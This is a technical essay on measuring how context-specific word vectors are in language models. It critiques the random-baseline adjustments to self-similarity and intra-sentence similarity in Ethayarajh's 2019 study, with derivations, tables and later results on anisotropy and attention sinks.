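At least three differences between contexts can lower a word's self-similarity: the word may have a different sense, it may have different neighbours or a different grammatical role, or it may be at a different position in the input. The comparison between same-sense and balanced sentences is the best evidence that sense has an effect, although sentences with different senses usually differ in their neighbours too.

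Coenen and colleagues took about 25,000 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses and joined each pair with "and". In one pair, a man "went" to London in the first sentence and "went" prone on his stomach in the second. Joining the sentences did not change what the word meant in either, but in BERT each vector moved towards the average vector of the other sense. In the last layer, the share of vectors closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43 to 8.23 per cent. Adding a random sentence had no such effect, so the extra length does not explain the shift. A word's vector can evidently pick up meaning from nearby words that do not change what the word means.

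Grammar also affects self-similarity. Hewitt and Manning found that, after a suitable linear transformation, the distances between BERT's vectors roughly reproduce a sentence's grammatical tree. Coenen and colleagues built on this finding and found signs that BERT represents grammar and word sense along largely separate directions. If so, when a word changes from subject to object, its vector can change along the directions for grammar but stay the same along those for sense. The cosine similarity between the word's two vectors would then fall even though its sense had stayed the same.

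Differences in position lower a word's self-similarity in the input layers of BERT and GPT-2, before neighbouring words have any influence. In GPT-2, first tokens also have unusual vectors in most later layers. A word that opens some sentences and appears later in others may therefore have low self-similarity for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, measured something close to self-similarity in five open models from 2023 and 2024, each with at least three billion parameters. They had another language model write sentences using each of 1,200 words. For each word, they averaged the angles between its last-layer vector in an initial sentence and its last-layer vectors in variants of that sentence. The variants used the word in another sense, paraphrased the sentence, shuffled its words, or replaced one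 earlier word with a synonym.

| Model | Other sense | Paraphrase | Shuffled words | One synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 55.64° | 39.22° | 52.86° | 15.26° |
| LLaMA2 | 59.51° | 40.61° | 56.75° | 15.21° |
| Mistral | 58.60° | 37.48° | 42.68° | 15.14° |
| OLMo | 63.58° | 43.18° | 47.95° | 16.51° |
| OpenELM | 51.13° | 28.41° | 29.65° | 10.33° |

In every model, a change of sense moved the vector 16 to 23 degrees further than a paraphrase did, which agrees with the results for BERT. But a paraphrase also moved the vector a long way, even though it keeps the word's sense and roughly the sentence's message. An angle of 39 degrees corresponds to a cosine of about 0.78, so these models don't have one fixed vector per sense either.

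The angles are hard to compare between models because Mahajan and colleagues did not subtract a random baseline. OpenELM has the smallest angle in every column, but its vectors for random words on their own are also unusually similar to each other. The table gives angles for the last layer only, so it doesn't show whether self-similarity falls in higher layers of these models, as it did in the models studied in 2019.

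In LLaMA3, shuffling had almost as much effect as a change of sense. This may not be due to position alone, because shuffling also changes a word's neighbours and often destroys the sentence's grammar. All five models compute a word's vector only from that word and the ones before it, so shuffling can also change which words influence the vector. A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only the position vectors, which is possible in BERT and GPT-2.

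## What subtracting the random baseline corrects and what it leaves

Ethayarajh subtracts the random baseline B, the average similarity between random words, because the same raw self-similarity can mean opposite things in different layers. Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. If B is 0, the word's vectors hardly change from one sentence to the next. If B is 0.99, the word's vectors are less alike than those of random words, which Ethayarajh takes as a sign of strong contextualisation. Subtracting B gives 0.95 in the first case and −0.04 in the second, so the score is lower where the word is more contextualised.

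He also reads the adjusted score on a fixed scale, where 1 means a word's vectors are not context-specific at all and 0 means they are as context-specific as possible. Subtraction produces this scale only when B is near 0. Of the layers he studied, only ELMo's input layer clearly meets that condition.

### The ceiling of the adjusted score

Cosine similarity is at most 1, so adjusted self-similarity is at most 1 − B, where B is the random baseline. A word with the same vector in every sentence reaches this maximum, which is 0.01 if B is 0.99 and 0.115 if B is 0.885. On the 2019 scale, both scores would mean that the word is almost maximally context-specific, even though its vector never changes.

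The table gives the ceiling for some of the baselines that Timkey and van Schijndel measured on Wikipedia text.

| Vectors | B | Adjusted score of a word whose vector never changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 0 | 0.066 | 0.934 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 0.896 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 0.870 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 0.630 |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.461 | 0.539 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 0.115 |
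| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 0.019 |

GloVe and Word2Vec both have a raw self-similarity of exactly 1, but subtracting the random baseline would give Word2Vec an adjusted score of 0.870. Read literally, that score would mean Word2Vec is slightly context-specific.

The ceiling also makes single scores hard to interpret. For example, Haket and Daniels's adjusted score of 0.17 for "duty" would be about a fifth of the maximum in a layer where B is 0.2, but 85 per cent of it where B is 0.8.

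The adjusted score can also be negative. The word in Ethayarajh's example scores −0.04, and a word whose vectors are on average at right angles to each other scores −B. But the average score across all words, weighted by how often each occurs, cannot be negative, because the average self-similarity weighted this way is at least B.

To see why, let p(w) be the share of all occurrences that belong to word w, and let m(w) be the mean of that word's vectors after scaling each to length 1. B is the squared length of m, the mean of all the scaled vectors. By the same reasoning, the self-similarity of w over an unlimited number of contexts is the squared length of m(w). The overall mean m is the weighted average of the word means, and multiplying out the squares gives

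Σ p(w) ‖m(w)‖² − ‖m‖² = Σ p(w) ‖m(w) − m‖².

The left side is the average self-similarity minus B. The right side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. (Mathematicians would say that squared length is a convex function.)

A toy layer with two words and two dimensions shows how one word can still fall below B. Suppose "dog" makes up 90 per cent of the occurrences and always has the vector (1, 0). "Mouse" makes up the rest. Half the time it means the rodent and has the vector (0, 1), and half the time it means the computer accessory and has the vector (0, −1). The overall mean is (0.9, 0), so B is 0.81. "Dog" has a self-similarity of 1 and an adjusted score of 0.19, while "mouse" has a self-similarity of 0 and an adjusted score of −0.81. The weighted average of the adjusted scores is 0.9 × 0.19 − 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is positive, as it must be.

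The average adjusted self-similarity in a layer therefore lies between 0 and 1 − B, apart from sampling error. If the baseline B is 0.99, the average lies between 0 and 0.01, regardless of how the model uses context. Any model with a baseline as high as the one Ethayarajh reports for GPT-2's last layer would look almost maximally context-specific.

The guarantee depends on how words are weighted. If "dog" and "mouse" counted equally, the average adjusted score in the toy layer would be −0.31. Ethayarajh averages over "uniformly randomly sampled words", which could mean that each distinct word counts once or that each occurrence does. The ceiling of 1 − B applies under either weighting.

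### The common mean and the residuals

The baseline affects every score in a layer, not only those near the ceiling. A simple model makes the size of the effect clear. Write each word vector in a layer as

v = μ + r,

where μ is the common mean vector and r is the residual, the part that differs between occurrences. Assume that all residuals have the same length s and are at right angles to μ. Every word vector then has the squared length ‖μ‖² + s². When we multiply two of them, the cross terms between μ and the residuals vanish, which leaves

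cos(v₁, v₂) = (‖μ‖² + s² cos(r₁, r₂)) / (‖μ‖² + s²).

The residuals average to zero over the whole layer, so the cosine between the residuals of two random occurrences also averages zero. Hence

B = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²),

and the formula for any pair becomes

cos(v₁, v₂) = B + (1 − B) cos(r₁, r₂).

Let c be the average cosine between the residuals of one word in different contexts. Averaging over all pairs of its occurrences gives

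self-similarity = B + (1 − B) c,
adjusted self-similarity = (1 − B) c.

Subtracting the baseline removes the added B from the score but leaves c multiplied by 1 − B. If c measures a word's stability across contexts, the adjusted score understates that stability more as B increases.

Take a word whose residuals have an average cosine of 0.5 in every layer of a model, while B rises from layer to layer:

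| B | Raw self-similarity | Raw − B | (Raw − B) / (1 − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The relation between the word's residuals stays the same throughout, but both scores change misleadingly. The raw score rises towards 1, as if the word were becoming less sensitive to context. The adjusted score falls to an eightieth of its starting value, which wrongly suggests that the word is becoming almost entirely context-specific.

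With c fixed at 0.5, the baselines measured on Wikipedia text would produce similar trends. The adjusted score in BERT would fall from 0.467 in the input layer to 0.247 in layer 11, then rise to 0.315 in layer 12. In GPT-2 it would fall from 0.270 in layer 8 to 0.058 in layer 12. These figures are calculated from the definitions using an assumed value of c, not a measured one. A fall in adjusted self-similarity is therefore not enough to establish that upper layers are more context-specific.

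*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) uses a similar model, in which each token's vector is a shared mean plus random noise. Its key quantity is the noise's squared length divided by the mean's, which equals (1 − B)/B. In 768 dimensions, noise in a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the mean, so assuming they are perpendicular is reasonable for such noise.

Timkey and van Schijndel report that in the upper layers of these models, a few coordinates have both a mean far from zero and a very large variance. Where that happens, real residuals can point along the common mean or against it, and they are unlikely to have equal lengths.

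### The same result in terms of distance

Fortunately, much of the result holds without either assumption. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so 1 minus the cosine is half the squared distance. Let D(w) be the average squared distance between two occurrences of word w, and D the average squared distance between two random occurrences. If S is the word's raw self-similarity, then

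S − B = (D − D(w)) / 2,
(S − B) / (1 − B) = 1 − D(w) / D.

The adjusted score is the difference between two distances, so if every distance in a layer shrinks by the same proportion, the score does too, even though the word's occurrences are as close together as before relative to everything else. The rescaled score, (S − B)/(1 − B), stays the same. It is 1 if the word's vector never changes and 0 if its occurrences are as far apart as those of random words.

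Distances do not depend on where the origin is. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) relies on this in a study of about six million Reddit comments. Its measure of how alike the comments are is an average cosine of length-1 vectors, which can equally be expressed as a squared distance, and subtracting a common mean from all the vectors does not change their distances from one another. (Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after the subtraction would change them.)

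The rescaled average over all words, weighted by occurrence, is the share of the variance that depends on which word occurs. It is the ratio of the variance between the word means, which is the sum of squares in the proof above, to the total variance of the scaled vectors, which is 1 − B. A rescaled average of 0.5 would mean that word identity accounts for half the variance in the layer and differences between occurrences of the same word, including differences in position, account for the other half. This share is close to what Ethayarajh wanted to know. The adjusted average gives only the amount of between-word variance.

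### Where subtraction is enough

The subtraction is still useful because, at any value of B, the sign of the adjusted score correctly shows whether a word's occurrences are more alike than chance.

Subtracting the random baseline B also doesn't change comparisons between words in the same layer, such as those involving stopwords, because B is the same for every word in the layer. Garí Soler and Apidianaki's comparisons within each layer would therefore be unaffected.

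Two of Ethayarajh's main conclusions are that upper layers are more context-specific than lower ones and that GPT-2 is the most context-specific of the three models. Both compare different layers or models, but the adjusted score has a different ceiling in each layer, and in the last layer GPT-2's ceiling is the lowest of the three.

The ceiling also affects a later experiment by Luo and colleagues. They measured adjusted self-similarity in BERT and RoBERTa for 1,000 words from film reviews that each appeared in at least ten sentences. Like Ethayarajh, they found lower values in higher layers. They then set to zero the coordinates with the most extreme values, one in BERT and two in RoBERTa. The average similarity of random words fell to near 0, and adjusted self-similarity rose.

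The rise in the adjusted score doesn't establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that each word's vectors had moved closer together, because removing a shared component also raises the score's ceiling. If B falls from 0.6 to 0 while c stays at 0.5, the adjusted score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the raw self-similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Their other conclusion, that researchers who ignore these coordinates can overstate how contextual the vectors are, is easier to accept because a low ceiling has that effect.

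### Dividing by 1 − B

The obvious repair is to divide the adjusted score by its ceiling:

rescaled self-similarity = (S − B) / (1 − B).

This recovers c exactly if the simple model's assumptions hold, and it is still the ratio of distances derived above if they don't. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, has the same form.

Rescaling can reverse a comparison between layers. For example, a word might have a raw self-similarity of 0.6 in a layer where B is 0.2, and 0.965 in a higher layer where B is 0.885. Its adjusted score falls from 0.4 to 0.08, so the word appears much more context-specific in the higher layer, but its rescaled score rises from 0.5 to about 0.7, which makes it appear less context-specific there.

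If raw self-similarity falls from one layer to the next while B rises, the adjusted and rescaled scores must both fall. This seems to happen in BERT's lower layers, where raw self-similarity falls in Garí Soler and Apidianaki's data and B rises on Wikipedia text. The two measurements come from different texts, but together they are decent evidence that BERT's vectors become more context-specific over its lower layers.

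The evidence is weaker near the top of BERT. Raw self-similarity and B both rise there, so whether the rescaled score rises or falls depends on how much each one rises. Settling this would require measuring both on the same text. The same is true of GPT-2's last four layers, where B nearly doubles, from 0.461 to 0.885. Raw self-similarity would have to rise from 0.73 to 0.94 over those layers for the rescaled score to stay at 0.5.

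Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, apply the rescaled formula to more recent models. They study questions that mix two languages, such as an English question containing a Korean book title. At each layer, they average a question's token vectors into one vector and measure whether the mixed question is closer to its all-English version or to its version in the other language. Their baseline is the average cosine between random pairs of English questions with different answers.

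The baselines are high in all ten models they list:

| Model | Baseline | Ceiling after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.794 | 0.206 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.873 | 0.127 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.878 | 0.123 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.886 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.911 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.915 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.938 | 0.062 |
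| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.979 | 0.021 |

With plain subtraction, two identical questions would score 0.206 in Aya-Expanse and 0.021 in Qwen3-30B, so a comparison between these models would mostly reflect their baselines.

Park and colleagues are mainly interested in the difference between two similarities, one to the English version and one to the other language. The same baseline is subtracted from both, so it cancels out in the difference and only the division has any effect. With the baselines in the table, a raw difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.05 in Aya-Expanse and 0.48 in Qwen3-30B. Park and colleagues point out that the division never changes which version is closer or the order of questions within a layer. But they warn that it can exaggerate differences in layers where the baseline is close to 1, so they plot raw values when they follow a model layer by layer.

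The warning applies to word vectors too, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the baseline, B. For a word with a self-similarity of 0.995, the rescaled score is 0.5 if B is 0.99 and 0.67 if B is 0.985. Estimates of B for GPT-2's last layer differ by far more than 0.005, so a rescaled score there would mean little unless the baseline and the self-similarity came from the same sample.

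The baselines for whole questions are not directly comparable with those for single words, because averaging over tokens raises the cosine. In the model of a shared mean plus noise, the noise partly cancels in an average, while the mean stays as it is. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* gives an approximation for the expected cosine between averages of m and n token vectors:

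1 − ½ρ (1/m + 1/n),

where ρ is the ratio of noise to mean, (1 − B)/B. If single tokens have a B of 0.5, ρ is 1, and two questions of 20 tokens each would have an expected cosine of about 0.95. The real effect is probably smaller, since tokens in the same question share a context and their residuals are not independent. Even so, a baseline above 0.9 for questions in a Qwen model doesn't imply that random words in that model have an average cosine above 0.9.

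Rescaling makes no difference to some comparisons. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how twelve small models arrange 21 emotions, using the cosines between the emotions' vectors in each model. The random baseline ranges from 0.491 in a Mistral model to 0.997 in a Gemma model, but the study keeps the raw cosines on the grounds that linear normalisation cannot remove the effect of anisotropy. This makes sense if the comparison uses correlations, because subtracting a constant from every cosine in a model and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change their correlation with another model's cosines.

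### Subtracting the mean vector first

The alternative is to correct the vectors before computing cosines. This method subtracts the mean of all the vectors in a layer from each vector, then takes the cosines between the residuals. In the simple model the result is again c. The average cosine between random residuals is close to 0, so the measure can reach 1 in every layer.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* uses this approach to compare programming languages. The mean-norm ratio below is its measure of the raw mean's relative length, and is shown next to the random-pair cosine. Each pair of figures gives a model's lowest and highest values across layers.

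| Model | Random-pair cosine | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

The last column is the square of the ratio and would equal B if all vectors in a layer had the same length. Its values are within about 0.02 of the random-pair cosines, so the two measures give nearly the same information for these models. The ratio is still useful as a check, because a large gap between its square and B would mean that some vectors are much longer than others and pull the raw mean towards them.

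Because no layer of the three models has a random-pair cosine below 0.74, the study subtracts the mean before all its later comparisons. It uses the mean of all the code samples when comparing programming languages with each other, and the mean of the code samples and English problem descriptions together when comparing code with English. The two settings therefore have different origins, so cosines from one are not fully comparable with cosines from the other.

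*The False Resonance* (2026) applies the same correction to vectors meant to capture emotion in speech. For 1,000 random pairs of recordings in each of six datasets, the raw cosines were consistently between 0.92 and 0.98, which left little room to tell a good match from a bad one. The corrected score is

cos(e₁ − μ, e₂ − μ),

where e₁ and e₂ are the vectors of two recordings and μ is the mean over the dataset in that evaluation. The same two recordings can thus have a different score in a different dataset. With word vectors, a mean computed from film reviews would likewise give somewhat different residuals from a mean computed from Wikipedia.

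Subtracting the mean and dividing by 1 − B give different answers when the assumptions of the simple model fail. Take a layer with a B of 0.6, in which a typical vector lies about 39 degrees from the cone's axis. Suppose that all the vectors of one word lie only 20 degrees from the axis, but lean away from it in directions at right angles to each other. The cosine between two of them is cos² 20°, or 0.88, and the rescaled score is 0.71. After subtraction of the mean, the cosine between them is only 0.19. (The calculation assumes that all vectors have length 1.)

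Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The word's vectors are close together compared with random vectors because they all stay near the axis, but they share little once the common direction is removed. The rescaled score is therefore better for measuring how much a word's vector moves, while subtracting the mean is better for finding out whether the word has a recognisable direction of its own.

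Subtracting the mean does not make a layer isotropic, and it did not make Mu and Viswanath's static embeddings isotropic either. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) define isotropy in *IsoScore* as equal variance in every direction, which does not depend on the mean. To test the average cosine as a measure of isotropy, they drew points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution with equal variance in all directions and moved its mean away from the origin. The average cosine rose towards 1, although the spread of the points did not change.

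Low similarity between random residuals therefore results from the subtraction and is not evidence of how the model spreads its vectors. The shift is very large for GPT-2. Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinates of its mean vector ranged from −32.36 to 198.19 on one collection of Wikipedia text.

A few coordinates can still dominate the cosine after the random baseline is subtracted. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates accounted for most of the variation in cosine similarity, both before and after they subtracted the mean. In those layers, a residual cosine of 0.5 may reflect agreement in three coordinates rather than in all 768.

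## Intra-sentence similarity: whether words in one sentence grow alike

Self-similarity measures how alike one word's vectors are across many sentences. Ethayarajh also compared the vectors of different words within a sentence, to see how they change as they take in more context. In "A dog is trying to get bacon off his back", "dog" and "bacon" share a context, so their vectors might become more alike from layer to layer. The context might instead change each vector differently and keep the two distinct.

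His measure, intra-sentence similarity, is the average cosine similarity between each word vector in a sentence and the mean of that sentence's word vectors. For a sentence s of n words, with vectors v₁ to vₙ in some layer,

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(s̄, vᵢ), where s̄ = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n.

He subtracted the same random baseline B as for self-similarity and interpreted the two measures together. If a sentence has high intra-sentence similarity and its words have low self-similarity, the model contextualises words simply by making their vectors converge, which he calls "less nuanced". If both are low, each word has a vector specific to its context but still distinct from those of the other words in the sentence.

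### The 2019 results

Ethayarajh averaged the adjusted measure over 500 randomly chosen sentences. In ELMo it rose in the upper layers. In BERT it fell, with exceptions such as layer 12, but the similarity between words in a sentence stayed above the baseline in every layer. Both models scored above 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2 the score was close to 0 in most layers and highest in the input layer, where neighbouring words have no influence yet.

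He relates ELMo's rise in intra-sentence similarity to the old linguistic idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. ELMo seems to extend this idea to the sentence, giving similar vectors to words that share one. He considers BERT's contextualisation more nuanced, because the sentence informs each word's meaning without making the meanings alike. He concludes from GPT-2 that high intra-sentence similarity is not inherent to contextualisation. He leaves to future work whether the differences come from the models' architecture.

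These interpretations assume that an intra-sentence similarity score of 0 means the words of a sentence are exactly as alike as random words. That generally isn't true, although the corresponding assumption holds for self-similarity.

### A word compared with a mean that contains it

The baseline B is an average cosine between two separate words, whereas intra-sentence similarity compares each word with a mean that includes the word itself. This can make unrelated words look similar. For example, a sentence of two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an intra-sentence similarity of 0.71, even though the cosine between the words is 0, because their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them.

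The general case is easy to work out if all the vectors in a sentence have the same length, which we can set to 1. As with the axis of the cone, the average cosine between the vectors and their mean is then just ‖s̄‖, the length of the mean. The earlier formula for the squared length of a mean gives

IntraSim = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n),

where c is the average cosine between pairs of different words in the sentence.

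With ten words and c = 0, the result is 0.32. To see what the adjusted score would be for a sentence whose words are no more alike than random ones, we can set c equal to B and then subtract B:

| B | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
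| 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Every entry is positive, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that the words in a sentence are alike. The score also depends on sentence length, especially when B is low. These figures follow from the definitions and the assumption of equal lengths, without any measurement of a model.

Leaving each word out of its own mean would remove only part of the problem. If B is 0.6 and every pair of words in a ten-word sentence has a cosine of 0.6, each word has a cosine of 0.80 with the mean of all ten and 0.75 with the mean of the other nine. 0.75 is still well above 0.6 because averaging cancels much of what differs between the words, so the mean lies closer to the axis of the cone than the individual words do.

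The formula can also be used to calculate the similarity between pairs of words, c, from a score. Suppose a layer has a B of 0.5 and ten-word sentences with an adjusted score of 0.20. The raw score is 0.70, which corresponds to c = 0.43. Because c is below B, the words of a sentence are slightly less alike than random words, although a positive adjusted score would normally be read as meaning they are more alike.

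### What remains of the ELMo and BERT results

We can apply the formula to the values of B that Timkey and van Schijndel measured for BERT on Wikipedia text. If ten-word sentences were no more coherent than random collections of words, BERT's adjusted score would be about 0.33 in the lowest layers, 0.24 in layer 11 and 0.29 in layer 12. It would stay above 0.20 throughout, fall towards the top and break the trend in layer 12. Ethayarajh reports much the same pattern from real sentences. (BERT normalises the output of every layer, which keeps the lengths of its vectors fairly similar, so the formula should be a reasonable guide here.)

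Words in a BERT sentence probably do have something in common, since each one attends to the others, but the 2019 scores are poor evidence for it. They are equally poor evidence that words in a sentence become less similar in the upper layers, because a rising B could have produced the decline by itself.

ELMo's rise is harder to explain by an increase in B alone. When B starts at 0, as it does in ELMo's input layer, increasing it can raise the score of a sentence of ten unrelated words by at most 0.02 before the score starts to fall. For 20 words, the largest possible gain is about 0.07. A larger rise would suggest that the words in a sentence do become more alike in ELMo, at least if their vectors have similar lengths. That would be unsurprising, since ELMo carries a running state from each word to the next.

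A suitable baseline is easy to construct from mock sentences. For each real sentence of n words, one would draw n words from n different sentences and compute their intra-sentence similarity in the same way. The average over many mock sentences would then replace B. Self-inclusion and the dependence on length would affect the real score and the baseline equally, so a difference of 0 would have its intended meaning. Comparing layers would still require dividing by 1 minus the new baseline, for the same reason as with self-similarity.

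One could also avoid the mean and average the cosines between pairs of words in the same sentence, for which B is the right baseline. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) matches its measure and baseline in this way for a related question. It averages the cosines between the vectors of the same tokens before and after a change to the preceding text, then subtracts the average cosine between vectors drawn at random from the same two sets.

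### GPT-2's scores are too low

The mismatch makes scores too high, so GPT-2's low scores are puzzling. In the 2019 study, the average similarity between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. With that average, ten unrelated words with vectors of equal length would have an adjusted score of 0.20, but Ethayarajh found scores close to 0 in most layers.

GPT-2's last-layer score needs no special explanation, because the expected score there is close to zero. It is 0.005 if B is 0.99, and 0.06 if B is 0.885, as Timkey and van Schijndel estimate. The scores in the intermediate layers are harder to explain.

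If the vectors had equal lengths, a raw score of 0.6 for a ten-word sentence would require an average cosine of only 0.29 between its words, half that of random words. It is hard to see why sharing a sentence would make words so unlike each other. Position could contribute a little, because only words from different sentences can share a position. In ten-word sentences, one random pair in ten does. Even if all those pairs had a cosine of 1, they would raise the random average by only about 0.04.

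Unequal vector lengths are a more promising explanation. If one word's vector is much longer than the rest, the sentence's mean vector points in nearly the same direction, and intra-sentence similarity mostly measures how similar the other words are to that one. In GPT-2, the long vector is most likely the first token's.

### The first token in GPT-2

In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors for the first tokens of different texts point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99.

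Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, give a likely reason. They studied why later tokens in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, direct so much of their attention to the first position, a pattern called an attention sink. The feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each position separately, turns the first token's position vector into one with very large values on a few coordinates. Later layers respond to those coordinates.

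Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by altering the model as it ran, on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. Normally, tokens in the second half of an input gave 56 per cent of their attention to the first position, averaged over the attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) in layers 4 to 11. When the researchers replaced the first position vector with the second, the share fell to under 2 per cent. When they instead erased the first token's word vector, the share stayed at 56 per cent. The experiment measured attention rather than cosines, but it strongly suggests that position, not the word, determines the most prominent part of the first token's vector. The rest of the sentence can't change that part, because the first token attends only to itself.

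The high cosine alone can't explain the near-zero scores, because a sentence has only one first token. The length of that token's vector matters too. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured vector lengths in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version than the one Ethayarajh used, on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. The first token's vector grew in length from about 500 to 3,600, mostly in layer 3, and was typically close to ten times as long as the others. GPT-2 can still work with a vector this long because each part of a layer rescales its input before using it.

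Only indirect figures are available for the small GPT-2. The forum post *the curious case of the bos token* examines a marker placed at the beginning of the input and reports that individual values at later positions are typically a hundred times smaller than the marker's largest values. This doesn't mean the marker's whole vector is a hundred times as long, because length depends on all 768 coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) plots the largest values in several GPT-2 models, including the small one, and shows that they stay on the same coordinates across layers.

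### Whether the first token can account for the scores

A calculation shows how long the first word's vector would have to be. It uses ten-word sentences in which the vectors of all words after the first have the same length and an average cosine of 0.6 with each other, whether or not they come from the same sentence. The first words of all sentences have the same direction. The table gives the adjusted intra-sentence similarity by the length of the first word's vector relative to the others, and by the cosine between the first word and the later ones. B is between 0.50 and 0.60 in these cases.

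| Cosine of first word with later words | Same length | 10 times | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.34 |

A long first vector can evidently bring the score down to about 0. If it is ten times as long as the others, as in GPT-2 Medium, it must also be nearly at right angles to them, but if it is 30 times as long, a cosine with them of a little under 0.4 is enough. The first token's length alone doesn't explain the near-zero result, because many combinations of length and cosine give scores well above or below 0. Without measurements of both for the small GPT-2, on sentences like Ethayarajh's, the explanation remains a conjecture.

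This explanation does fit the change from the input layer to the later ones. The very large values appear only after the first layer has processed the position vector, so no single word should dominate the mean in layer 0. With the input-layer B of 0.484 from Wikipedia text, ten unrelated words of equal length would score 0.25. GPT-2's highest score in the 2019 study was in layer 0. Ethayarajh contrasts this peak with the contextualised layers, but it may occur only because the first token does not yet have very large values in layer 0.

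The conjecture also assumes that the first word of each sentence was in the first position. If a start marker came before it and Ethayarajh left the marker out of the mean, the marker would have had the long vector and the words would have been unaffected.

Three tests that need little compute could test the conjecture. The first two are to leave the first word out of each sentence's mean and to scale all vectors to length 1 before averaging them. If the conjecture is right, either change should raise GPT-2's scores to around 0.2 in the middle layers. The third is to measure the modified models that Baroni and colleagues trained to work without the usual rescaling step. In their modified GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, and the model predicts text almost as well as the original. If intra-sentence similarity were much higher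 in the modified model, the original's long first vector would be the likely cause of the difference, although the retraining could have changed other things too.

Each word in a mock sentence would need to come from the same position in a real sentence, so that every mock sentence has exactly one first token, as real sentences do. If words were drawn without regard to position, some mock sentences would have several first tokens, with their very long vectors, and others would have none.

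When Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dominant coordinates, intra-sentence similarity rose from layer to layer much more consistently across their models. This is another hint that a few extreme values shaped the 2019 curves.

### Bidirectional attention in Sheared-Llama

Ethayarajh's question about architecture is hard to answer by comparing ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, because they differ in almost everything. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, came closer to answering it by comparing variants of one model, Sheared-Llama, a version of Llama cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. Like GPT-2, it normally lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In one variant, tokens can attend in both directions, and further training to predict hidden words helps the model adapt. Two more variants, one supervised with labelled pairs of texts and one unsupervised,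 add contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts dissimilar ones.

Words from the same sentence became more alike in deeper layers in two variants of Sheared-Llama, one with only bidirectional attention and one with supervised contrastive learning. Unsupervised contrastive learning did not reduce their similarity much compared with the original model. BERT also reads in both directions but generally had the lowest similarity in the late layers, so bidirectional attention doesn't make the words of a sentence converge in every model. Its effect in Sheared-Llama may be partly due to training that the original model did not receive.

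The rise within sentences may be no more than a rise in B. Feng and colleagues describe no subtraction of a baseline, and they note that random words showed a similar trend. The average cosine of random words was higher with bidirectional attention than without it in every hidden layer, and highest of all with supervised contrastive learning. (The paper's conclusion credits bidirectional attention with making the vectors more isotropic, but its results and introduction report the opposite.)

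Feng and colleagues also give no formula for their intra-sentence measure, and the choice could matter a great deal for Llama models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that recent models can amplify a token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others. In LLaMA2-7B, according to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), extreme values appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. One such token could have dominated the result if Feng and colleagues compared each word with the sentence mean, but the length of its vector would have had no effect if they averaged cosines between pairs of words. The token isn't always the first in the input. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B the extreme values occur at the first full stop, unless the input begins with a start marker.

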